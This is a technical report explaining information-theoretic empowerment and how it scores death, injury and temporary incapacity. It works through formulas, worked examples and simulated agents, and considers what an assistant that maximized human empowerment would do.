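# How information-theoretic empowerment scores death, injury and temporary incapacity

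## What empowerment measures and how it is computed

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later perceive. The agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a character in a computer game. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different results, and zero when the agent's choice of action makes no difference to the result.

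Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a utility function (a rule that ranks situations from worse to better) for artificial agents that nobody would have to redesign for every new task and body. They thought money, status in a group of chimpanzees and the number of available moves in the board game Othello were alike in that having more of any of them lets you do more things later. Their advice for an agent with nothing particular to do was "keep your options open", and empowerment is the formula they gave for it. Other researchers have since proposed that AI assistants should protect or raise the empowerment of the people they serve, so the score the formula gives a person now matters.

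### From actions to sensor readings

The formula is based on a model of an agent and its world called the perception-action loop. At each time step, the agent reads its sensors and picks an action. The action changes the world, including the agent's own body, and the changed world determines the next sensor reading. To measure what the agent could do rather than what it usually does, Klyubin and colleagues cut the link from sensors to actions and let the actions vary freely. This leaves a channel in the information-theoretic sense, with an action a as its input and a later sensor reading s′ as its output. The channel is described by the probabilities p(s′ | a) of each reading given each action.

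Mutual information is the amount that the output of a channel reveals, on average, about the input:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about something in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the reading before the action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Suppose a person turns on a lamp half the time, using a switch that always works. Looking at the lamp then answers a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person turns it on nine times in ten, the mutual information is only 0.47 bits because the answer was mostly predictable, even though the switch works just as well.

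Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the most information that can pass from input to output, maximized over all ways of choosing the input, so the lamp has a capacity of 1 bit however seldom anyone touches it. Empowerment is the capacity of the agent's own channel, given the current state s of the world:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) that the agent could put on its actions. The formula includes the current state because the same action can have different effects in different states. The horizon n is the number of time steps over which the effects of actions count. When n is greater than one, A stands for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the reading after the last one. In the usual version, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and carries it out without observing the results along the way. In "closed-loop"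 versions, later actions can respond to what has happened so far.

Empowerment depends a good deal on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the reader's sense of which hand moved counts too. Later work often uses the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings, which leaves the agent's senses out of the calculation.

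### Counting the outcomes

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) prove this in *Empowerment*. Once the action is known, no uncertainty about the outcome is left, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information is just H(S′). This entropy is largest when all N distinguishable outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by weighting its actions suitably, and its maximum is log₂ N.

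A walker on an endless line can step left, step right or stay, and perceives only its own position. After n actions it can be at any position within n places of its start, because it can take k steps to reach a position k places away and stay put for the remaining actions. It can therefore reach 2n + 1 positions, so its empowerment is log₂(2n + 1).

| Horizon n | Action sequences | Reachable positions | Empowerment in bits |
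|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 21 | 4.39 |

Most of the sequences end in the same place as another sequence. Of the nine two-step sequences, three bring the walker back to where it began and only one reaches the far left. If the walker chose among all nine at random, it would end up in the middle positions too often, and the mutual information would be 2.20 bits. The maximization gives more weight to the sequences that reach the far left and far right, which raises the mutual information to 2.32 bits. A wall directly to the walker's left cuts the reachable positions to n + 1, and at a horizon of two the score falls to 1.58 bits.

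The original paper puts the same walker on a square grid, where it can move in four directions. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives a score of 5.93 bits. If the walker can see and push a nearby box, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because an outcome now includes where the box ended up.

The horizon limits which effects count towards empowerment. A locked door ten steps away makes no difference to the score of a walker with a horizon of five steps. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart one way or the other for ten steps, and its only sensor reads the pole's angle. Past a certain initial lean, empowerment drops abruptly to zero because the pole falls and ends at the same angle whatever the agent does. The agent is unharmed and can still push the cart, so the zero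 means only that its pushes can't change the final reading within the horizon.

The score also depends on whether the output is the final state or the whole path. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole path, which can raise the score but never lower it. For the walker on the line, every sequence of moves traces a different path, so the score for three steps is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, compared with 2.81 bits for the final position alone.

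When outcomes are noisy, counting them is not enough, and the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It assigns some probability to every action sequence, shifts probability toward the sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome, and repeats until the result barely changes. Noise reduces capacity. If a loose contact leaves the lamp in the wrong state 11 times in 100, the capacity of its switch falls from 1 bit to about half a bit. At 50 times in 100, the capacity is zero, even though the lamp still goes on and off.

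The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. A walker on the grid has five actions, so there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, or nearly ten million for ten steps. Many papers therefore use short horizons or approximations.

### A score for states, and two ways to act on it

The distribution p(a) that achieves the capacity is used only to compute the score and does not describe how the agent behaves. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) compared the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates the point with an agent at the edge of a cliff. Jumping is another possible action with its own outcome, so it adds to the score of standing at the edge. The agent still does not jump, because the state at the bottom has a low score.

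Some work uses "empowerment" to mean the mutual information that an agent's actual policy produces, rather than the channel capacity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity effective empowerment and the second potential empowerment. A walker that always steps left has zero effective empowerment because its action never varies, but its one-step capacity is still 1.58 bits. Several recent assistants maximize effective empowerment because it is easier to estimate from observed behaviour.

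To choose actions using these scores, an agent usually follows a greedy maximization rule. For each available action, it predicts the next state and computes the empowerment there, then picks the action with the highest result (or the highest average, if the next state is uncertain). On the cart, this rule balances the pole upright even though no one specified balance as a goal. The "classical empowerment controller" in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) is the continuous counterpart, which pushes the system in the direction in which empowerment rises fastest from its current state.

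Cumulative maximization adds up the scores of all the states the agent will pass through. Ji and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as the expected value of

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later states count. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, work with a sum of this kind and note that the non-cumulative setting is the typical one for empowerment.

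The two rules can choose differently when the route to a better state leads through a worse one. Suppose an agent is in a room that scores 2 bits for as long as it stays. It can leave through a passage that scores 1 bit and leads, one step later, to a hall that scores 3 bits from then on. The greedy agent compares 1 with 2 and never leaves. The cumulative agent compares 2/(1 − γ) for staying with 1 + 3γ/(1 − γ) for going, and it goes if γ is above one half. Something similar happened in a simulated dungeon that Salge and Polani describe. A companion character driven by its own two-step empowerment would not enter a narrow corridor because the corridor lowered its score.

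A longer horizon can have a similar effect. If the horizon is long enough to reach the hall from inside the passage, the places in the hall already count toward the passage's own score, and even a greedy agent may go in. The horizon sets how many steps ahead each score covers, while the discount factor is a separate setting that determines how much weight later scores carry.

### Human empowerment

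In all of these examples the agent acts for itself, but Salge and Polani proposed that a robot could act to raise someone else's score. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. To apply this law, a robot must understand the word "harm", whose meaning people dispute in court. Salge and Polani looked for a quantity that a robot could compute instead. They defined human empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the person's sensors, and the robot chooses its own actions to maximize that capacity.

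In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its position makes no difference. The robot therefore has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to get past within the horizon, which they call the central free parameter of the computation.

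To compute such a score, the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, which treats the robot's own behaviour as part of the person's surroundings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalize this by holding the robot's policy fixed and maximizing over everything the person might do. They add that the maximizing behaviour is "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction of what the person will do.

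Empowerment appeals to builders of assistants because nobody has to work out what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) tested an assistant of this kind with real users, using a proxy that takes less computation than the full calculation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, using effective empowerment summed over time, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied a related objective to language models. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear connection with the ability to attain goals. They base their own measure of power on a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals.

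Salge and Polani intended human empowerment to protect people from anything that would destroy them or reduce their ability to act. But the formula includes only actions, outcomes and a time horizon. It doesn't record whether a person is alive, or whether someone who cannot act now will be able to act again after the horizon. A dead person scores zero, and a patient under anesthesia may also score low because they can do little. This report examines how empowerment scores people who can do little or nothing, temporarily or permanently, and how an assistant that relied on those scores would act.

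## Why death has zero channel capacity

Death scores zero because nothing that happens afterwards depends on what the dead person does. This follows from the formula, without a separate penalty for dying. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes zero empowerment as the natural representation of a system's "death", and Salge and Polani make the same point about a robot that breaks down. The proof rests on assumptions about the model, and if they fail, a dead person can have a positive score.

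### The proof

Jung and colleagues write the mutual information between actions and outcomes as a sum. When the number of outcomes is finite, it is

I(A; S′ | s) = sum over a and s′ of p(a) × p(s′ | s, a) × log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)]

Here a can be one action or a sequence of actions. The fraction compares the probability of an outcome after a particular action with p(s′ | s), the outcome's average probability over all actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each one.

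Let d be the state of being dead, and suppose that d is an absorbing state, meaning one that no action can leave.

1. After one step from d the state is d again, whichever action the calculation tries. The same holds at the next step, so every sequence of n actions ends in d.
2. The probability of ending in d is therefore 1 for every sequence, and the average of these probabilities is also 1.
3. The fraction equals 1 and its logarithm equals 0, so every term in the sum is zero. This holds for every input distribution p(a).
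4. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any input distribution achieves. All of them achieve zero, so E(d) = 0.

The world keeps changing after a real death, as the body cools, relatives arrive and the weather shifts. The proof still works if these outcomes are uncertain, as long as their probabilities are the same for every action. Each probability then equals its average over the actions, so the fraction is still 1. Being unable to leave a state doesn't by itself reduce the score to zero, because a prisoner can still choose where in the cell to stand.

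Conversely, capacity is above zero if actions make any difference to the outcome. Suppose two action sequences lead to different outcome distributions, and the agent picks each half the time. The mutual information is then the average of two relative entropies, which measure how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them. Relative entropy is zero only when two distributions are identical, and neither distribution is identical to the midpoint, so the mutual information is positive. Capacity is the maximum mutual information, so it is positive too. Capacity is therefore zero exactly when outcomes do not depend on actions, though it can be very close to zero when they do. If all a person can do is raise the chance of some event from 50% to 51%, the score is about 0.00007 bits.

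*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition by starting from the environment. It defines a system's plasticity as how much the system's inputs influence its outputs, and proves that an agent has zero empowerment exactly when its environment has zero plasticity in response to it. A zero therefore describes the connection between a person and their surroundings. That connection may have failed because the body stopped working, or because nothing around a healthy body responds to it.

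### Living people can also score zero

If someone drifting on a raft without a paddle is equally likely to come ashore at any of 16 places, the uncertainty about the landing place is 4 bits. Knowing what the passenger did on the raft doesn't reduce it, so the mutual information is 4 − 4 = 0. For a dead person in a single absorbing state, it is 0 − 0 = 0. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, workshop slides by Jung and Polani (2011), shows both cases side by side, one where all actions lead to the same next state and one where all actions lead to the same random spread of next states.

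If the horizon ends when the raft lands, it doesn't count that the passenger may be walking along the beach an hour later. Measuring the 4 bits of uncertainty separately wouldn't distinguish the passenger from a corpse, which could also land at any of the 16 places. Salge and colleagues write that, from the empowerment perspective, "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". The proof shows only that death implies a score of zero under its assumptions, and a living agent can also score zero.

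A robot can also compute a capacity of zero for a person because of its own ignorance. Salge and Polani note that noise in the world and errors in a robot's model lower the score in the same way. Suppose a robot doesn't know which way round a lamp switch works and considers both ways equally likely. In its model, the lamp comes on half the time whichever way the person moves the switch, so the computed capacity is zero, although the real capacity is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment computed without knowing the state of the world is never higher than the average computed with that knowledge. A robot with a poor model of someone's surroundings can therefore treat a capable person as almost powerless.

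### Risk of death as an erasure channel

Most dangers bring a chance of death rather than certain death. The erasure channel, a model from communication engineering, has the same structure. It delivers either the symbol intact or a mark showing that the symbol was lost. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) defines the channel for q possible symbols, with the mark as an extra output, and finds that using all the symbols equally often achieves the capacity. If the probability of loss is e, the capacity is (1 − e) log₂ q. *Capacity of Burst Noise-Erasure Channels With and Without Feedback and Input Cost* (2017) also gives this formula.

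To apply this to a person, suppose that they die within the horizon with probability e whatever they do, and that after a death the outcome shows only that they died. Let D record whether they died. The outcome always reveals D, so the information splits into two parts:

I(A; S′) = I(A; D) + I(A; S′ | D)

The first part is zero because the risk is the same for every action. The second is an average over the two cases. With probability e the person dies and the outcome contains nothing about their actions. With probability 1 − e they survive and the outcome contains as much as it would have done without the danger. Every input distribution loses the same fraction of its information, so the maximum does too:

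E = (1 − e) × E(given survival)

A person with 16 reachable outcomes scores 4 bits when there is no risk of death. A 1% risk lowers the score to 3.96 bits, a 50% risk to 2 bits, and certain death to zero. With the 1% risk, the total uncertainty about the outcome rises to 4.04 bits because it now includes whether the person survives. But 0.08 bits of that uncertainty remain even when the action is known, so the score is the difference, 3.96 bits.

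Because death scores zero, a risk of death lowers a person's expected empowerment in proportion to their current score. For someone with a score of 2 bits, a 1% risk lowers it by 0.02 bits. This proportionality also determines how large an injury is equivalent to a given risk of death.

The formula requires death to be distinguishable from every outcome of living. Suppose the model records only the body's location, and anyone who dies ends up at their starting point, which is also one of the 16 places they could have chosen. Death is then recorded the same way as a decision to stay put, and the score for a 1% risk of death drops a little further, to 3.92 bits.

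### Death as one more outcome

The erasure formula doesn't apply when people can choose whether to die. If a person can reach 16 living outcomes and can also reliably bring about their own death, they have 17 distinguishable outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. The option to die adds as much empowerment as another living outcome would, although empowerment falls to zero once the person dies.

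Jumping off the cliff that Salge and Polani describe is an option of this kind. They add that noise makes the agent move back from the edge, because it might fall by accident. To see how much noise this takes, suppose, as above, that flat ground offers 16 outcomes. The edge offers the same 16 plus a deliberate jump, but every walk there carries some chance of slipping. If that chance is 1%, the edge scores 4.01 bits, slightly more than the 4 bits of flat ground. At 2% it scores 3.95 bits. The two are equal at about 1.2%.

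A fence would prevent both the slips and the jump. For a walker who slips less than 1.2% of the time, the fence lowers the score, so an assistant that compared only the scores with and without the fence would leave the edge open. It would do this for both a careful climber and someone who intends to jump, because the score does not include what the person is likely to do. The assistant can tell the two apart only if it also predicts which state each will enter next.

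The amount that the option of dying adds to a person's empowerment score shrinks quickly at longer horizons. After two rounds of 16 choices, a person might reach 256 different living outcomes, while death is still a single state. The option of dying then raises the score from 8 bits to 8.006.

### The model has to include the body

The proof assumed that a dead person's actions have no effect. Whether this holds in a model depends on what its designer counts as an action, because the calculation sets the action directly and works out what follows. If the action is "the right arm goes up", setting it for a corpse raises the corpse's arm, and the dead person gets a positive score. If the action is a nerve signal to the arm, the model can show that the muscle no longer responds.

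Even using nerve signals as the channel's input can give the wrong score, because it leaves out the brain that normally sends them. If a person's brain has permanently stopped working but a ventilator keeps the rest of the body alive, the nerves and muscles may still work. A calculation that supplies its own nerve signals would then show plenty of control. The score is zero only if the model includes the brain as a part of the body that can fail.

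Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI could simply aim to empower people, but it also raises a closely related problem. Cannell writes that the simple empowerment formula implicitly treats the agent as a black box outside the world that can always send any sequence of bits into it. Real agents are physical objects, so something can take apart an agent's mind or unplug the wire that carries its output. Cannell proposes modeling the agent so that "action" means the agent's predicted physical influence rather than whatever appears at a fixed output.

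Cannell considers a second version of the problem more serious. Some fairly short string of characters would give anyone who typed it today control of cryptocurrency worth billions of dollars. Channel capacity counts that wealth as already available to them, although nobody can work out the string. In the same way, it would count abilities that a living person has no means of using. Cannell suggests counting only what the agent could feasibly compute and do.

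Abel and colleagues' definition of empowerment maximizes over a chosen set of possible agents. Limits on action, memory or computation shrink this set, which can lower the maximum but never raise it. For a dead person, the set contains only one behaviour, doing nothing. A channel with only one possible input carries no information, so this definition also gives zero empowerment.

Cannell concludes that these problems matter little for safety, because any powerful AI will have to solve them for itself anyway. This is persuasive about the AI's knowledge, since a capable system will certainly know that dead people don't move. But the score is calculated by overriding what the person would really do, and someone still has to decide where in the body the override begins, because good predictions don't determine that.

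### Own sensors or the state of the world

The proof also does not specify what counts as the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues use the agent's own sensor readings and explicitly exclude effects that only other agents or an all-knowing observer would detect. Cannell prefers the future state of the world, because an agent can easily inflate a score based on its sensors. In a text world, a command that echoes whatever the agent types gives the agent nearly complete control over what it reads. A mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world.

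Both choices of outcome give a score of zero to a person who is already dead, because nothing they do from then on affects anyone's sensors or the world. The scores can differ for a person who is still alive but will die before the horizon ends. Suppose this person can sign a will naming any one of 16 heirs. If the outcome is their own final sensor reading, they score zero, because they perceive nothing at the end of the horizon whichever heir they name. If the outcome is the state of the world, they score 4 bits, because the inheritance shows which heir they named.

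The risk formula also changes when the outcome is the state of the world. The case in which the person dies no longer contributes zero, because the effects of their earlier actions remain. If the person can only name an heir, their choice has the same effect whether they live or die. Their score is therefore 4 bits at any risk of death, and an assistant using that score would have no reason to reduce the risk.

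How long such a trace lasts depends on how the world passes it on. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) analyses a signal that goes through the same noisy channel again and again. Suppose a dying person leaves a yes-or-no wish that others pass on by word of mouth, and each retelling has a 1% chance of reversing it. After 10 retellings 0.56 bits remain, and after 100, 0.013 bits. In general, if every input has some chance of producing every output, capacity falls exponentially towards zero. Some capacity survives forever if the world has two or more sets of states that never lead into one another, as with an entry in a register that nobody can alter.

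Designers can also choose something in between. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count, and selecting all of them gives the full state. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), empowerment with a location sensor measures only the agent's influence over where it will be. Salge and Polani warn that the choice of human sensors strongly affects which of a person's abilities a robot will protect.

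### Whether the score falls as death approaches

Cannell writes that an agent about to die has near zero empowerment, and that "empowerment collapses to zero with time until death". The walker on an endless line, with its three possible actions, provides a test. The horizon is ten moves, and the walker will certainly die after a given number of further moves, with its body staying where it fell. The table gives the walker's score in bits for three choices of outcome.

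| Moves left before death | Own final sensor reading | Final state of the world | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4.39 | 4.39 | 15.85 |
| 9 | 0 | 4.25 | 14.26 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.46 | 7.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the outcome is the walker's own final reading, the score stays at its full value until death comes within the horizon. It then drops to zero at once, even though the walker can still make nine moves and perceive their effects. The score falls gradually only if the time of death is uncertain, because the probability of dying within the horizon then rises gradually and the erasure formula applies.

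Cannell's description fits best when the outcome is the whole path. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this score can't exceed the number of moves in the horizon times log₂ of the number of actions. When a path ends early in an absorbing state, they fill the remaining steps by repeating that state. The repetitions add no information, so only the moves before death count, and the walker loses 1.58 bits with each move that passes.

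If the outcome is defined as the final state of the world, the claim is true only once the person has no moves left. A person with k moves left can convey at most k times log₂ of the number of actions, however the outcome is defined, so the score must reach zero when the moves run out. But someone whose last act is to sign one of 16 names still scores 4 bits just before signing, nearly as much as the healthy walker.

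These differences affect what an assistant would do. Postponing the walker's death from nine moves away until after the horizon would raise the score by 4.39 bits if the outcome is the walker's own final reading, but by only 0.14 bits if it is the final state of the world. If the assistant can't postpone the death, the score based on the final reading is zero whatever it does. An assistant using that score therefore has no reason to help a dying person write a will, while one that scores the final state of the world does.

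## How simulated agents behave when death scores zero

In simulations, agents that maximize empowerment usually keep themselves alive, even without a penalty for dying. Because death scores zero, a greedy agent avoids it whenever another available option scores higher. Experiments differ in whether a failed agent can try again or can never act again.

### Poles, pendulums and a bicycle

In Klyubin and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment, each push on the cart applies 10 newtons for 0.06 seconds, so the ten-push horizon covers 0.6 seconds. The score drops to zero after a fall because the pole stops when it is horizontal, and in the equations of motion pushing the cart cannot turn a horizontal pole. The program does not label a fall as a failure.

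If the pole starts at rest, the score is highest when the pole is upright and mostly declines as the lean increases, so the greedy rule keeps the pole up. Well past the critical lean, both pushes lead to a score of zero, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

The safest state, a pole standing upright and still, scores up to 0.07 bits less than a pole that leans a little but is swinging back towards the vertical, because the swinging pole can reach slightly more angles. The agent balances the pole anyway, since no sequence of its own pushes leads into the higher-scoring states.

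Jung and colleagues applied the greedy rule to a pendulum, a bicycle and a double pendulum. The table compares them with the cart.

| System | Actions | Horizon | Sequences | After a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Push left or right | 10 | 1,024 | Pushes no longer affect the pole |
| Pendulum | Five motor torques | 3 | 125 | The motor can swing it up again |
| Bicycle | Shift weight or turn the handlebar, either way, or do nothing | 3 | 125 | Absorbing state |
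| Double pendulum | Full torque either way, or a ready-made balancing action | 5 | 243 | The motor can swing it up again |

The pendulum starts hanging down, and its motor is too weak to lift it in one movement. The agent swung it back and forth, brought it upright and held it there for the rest of a 20-second run. The movements were nearly the same as those produced by a controller that Jung and colleagues had optimized for this task. The double pendulum resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips, and the agent brought it into a handstand and kept it there. The designers had helped by supplying a third action that works only near the handstand, because full torque in either direction is too coarse for balancing.

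Both results show that empowerment is high in unstable positions, where small differences in action produce large differences in outcome. Neither is really about death, since a hanging pendulum can still move. The bicycle is a better test of survival because it counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees, and after that no action changes anything. Jung and colleagues started it from combinations of 11 leans and 13 tipping speeds, and checked whether it was still upright after 20 seconds. The agent kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of these starts, and many of the failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered.

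For each system, the designers informally chose the shortest horizon that produced the behavior they wanted, and they found suitable noise levels by trial and error. The results therefore show that some settings lead to survival, but not that every reasonable setting would.

The agent also knew the physics in advance in these runs, but Jung and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the pendulum agent learned the physics as it went along. To encourage exploration, they raised the score of any next state that the agent could not yet predict well, up to the maximum possible for the number of sequences. The agent settled into its final behavior after 3 episodes, compared with 23 to 165 for a standard learning algorithm that was given the goal explicitly. The simulation returned the pendulum to its starting position every 500 steps, so the agent could recover from mistakes. An agent that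 could die would also give a high score to an unfamiliar fatal state, but it could not correct that mistake in a later episode.

### The dungeon companion

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) tested whether an agent would protect someone else as well as itself. In a simple dungeon game, a player, a computer-controlled companion and some enemies take turns to move one step, shoot or do nothing. The enemies always chase or shoot at the nearest opponent. Each character has health points, and one whose health runs out is dead and has zero empowerment.

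The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. It rewards the companion for staying where it can affect what happens to the player, so the companion follows the player even into the narrow corridor it would otherwise avoid. All three scores use a horizon of two actions. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment.

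In the first scenario, an enemy is about to kill the player, and the companion shoots the enemy. The companion does this with any positive weight on the player's empowerment, even if the enemy doesn't threaten the companion, but it has no reason to help if the weight is zero.

At first the companion protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. In this game, as in many others, a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy character can. A wound therefore made no difference to the score unless death followed within two actions. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the rules of the companion's model so that some of a wounded character's actions have no effect, with half of them failing at half health. After this change the companion also protected the player from injury when death was not imminent.

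In another scenario, enemies threaten the player and the companion at the same time. If the player can survive the next shot, the companion first gets out of its own enemy's way and lets the player take the hit. It then kills the player's attacker, and finally its own. If the player has only one health point left, the companion saves the player and dies.

The weighted sum explains both choices. Suppose each of the three scores is 4 bits while everyone is well, a wound lowers the player's score by 1 bit, and dead characters perceive nothing.

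| | Companion saves itself | Companion dies saving the player |
|---|---|---|
| Player would be wounded | 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Player would be killed | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |

Transfer empowerment disappears if either the companion or the player dies, because it needs a living companion to act and a living player to perceive the result. When one of them has to die, the choice depends only on the companion's own empowerment and the player's, and the player's has the larger weight. A companion with those two weights swapped would let the player die. Scoring death as zero makes it a finite loss, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

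The companion also tended to run away from the player. It had no prediction of the player's next action, so it treated every possible action as equally likely, including shooting the companion. If one of the player's six actions is a fatal shot and the other five make no difference, standing in the line of fire lowers the companion's expected score by a sixth, even though a real player would almost never fire that shot.

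Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this with an assumption of trust. When the companion averages over what the player might do, it now leaves out any action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero. The companion then stayed within the player's range more readily. The rule identifies betrayal only by this drop to zero, so in a game with sleeping potions it would exclude giving the companion a potion that lasts longer than its horizon, just as it excludes shooting the companion.

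The later paper *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, 2018) reversed the objective, with adversaries that choose actions to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. Killing the player would reduce the player's score to its minimum, but so would a trap that leaves the player with nothing useful to do until the horizon has passed.

### Agents that maximize path entropy

Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues have developed a rival measure that also makes agents avoid death without a penalty. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to make their future paths through actions and states as varied as possible. The value of a state is the expected sum, over all future time steps t, of

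γᵗ × [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is after the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Empowerment subtracts the unpredictability that remains once the action is known, whereas path entropy adds it, or ignores it if β is zero.

A dead agent has only one action, which is to stay dead, and the result is certain. Both entropies are therefore zero at every later step, so nothing more is added to the sum after death. This zero depends on the designers having removed the other actions. The passenger on the drifting raft has zero empowerment but would have positive path entropy, because they can still move about on the raft in many ways.

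The preference for unpredictability can be strong. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that makes a single choice and then stays in an absorbing state. One option reveals a hidden fact about the world, and the other leads at random to one of two states. With both weights equal to one, the best policy chooses the random option two-thirds of the time, even though that option reveals nothing.

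Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested their agents in several worlds, with these results:

- In a grid of four rooms, the agent loses one unit of energy per step and dies when it has none left. It visited all four rooms when its energy was high, and headed almost straight for food when it was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source.
- In a chase, a simulated mouse dies if a cat catches it. It lured the cat around an obstacle to get at the food, about equally often in each direction. A mouse rewarded simply for being alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.
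- On a cart, the agent dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge. It swung the pole from side to side within those limits.
- A four-legged simulated robot, which dies if its body touches the ground or rises too high, learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin.

In the grid, an empowerment agent with a five-step horizon moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, one with a three-step horizon kept the pole close to upright. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) reports the same contrast. These comparisons mainly show a difference in the variety of behavior, which is what path entropy rewards. They do not show that empowerment is worse at keeping an agent alive.

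A more recent version adds uncertainty about food. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put food in two opposite corners of a five-by-five grid. The agent must visit a corner to learn whether it has food, and it can no longer move once its energy reaches zero. The path-entropy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. The comparison agent used active inference, which steers towards states the designers have marked as preferable while reducing uncertainty. When its choices were about as random and it lived about as long as the path-entropy agent, it made the trip 3.8 times per thousand steps. The designers had to mark zero energy as undesirable for the active-inference agent, but not for the path-entropy agent.

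The empowerment agent in this experiment stayed near one food source. The other source was eight moves away, beyond the agent's horizon of five, so the agent could not take it into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not try a horizon of ten because it required too much computation. The agent's behavior therefore reflects both the empowerment measure and the limit on computation.

Path entropy is easier to compute over long periods because it is additive. The entropy of a long path equals the entropy of its first half plus the expected entropy of its second half. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, point out that the mutual information between a sequence of actions and a sequence of states is not generally additive. A designer can still add up the empowerment scores of successive states, as Leibfried and colleagues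 do, but the total is not the empowerment of the whole path.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also compare their approach with an infinite penalty for death. An agent facing that penalty would stay as far as it could from anything fatal and would always act the same way. A path-entropy agent loses only the variety it would otherwise have had when it dies, so it uses the whole safe region. In the chase, a mouse close to starvation would even risk getting caught to reach the food.

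### Losing control and getting it back

In the bicycle, dungeon and path-entropy experiments, death is permanent and no agent falls asleep. The bicycle and dungeon agents also have accurate models of what death does. Their behavior is evidence that a zero score can keep agents away from permanent loss of control. It doesn't show how they would treat a state that scores zero for a while and then ends on its own.

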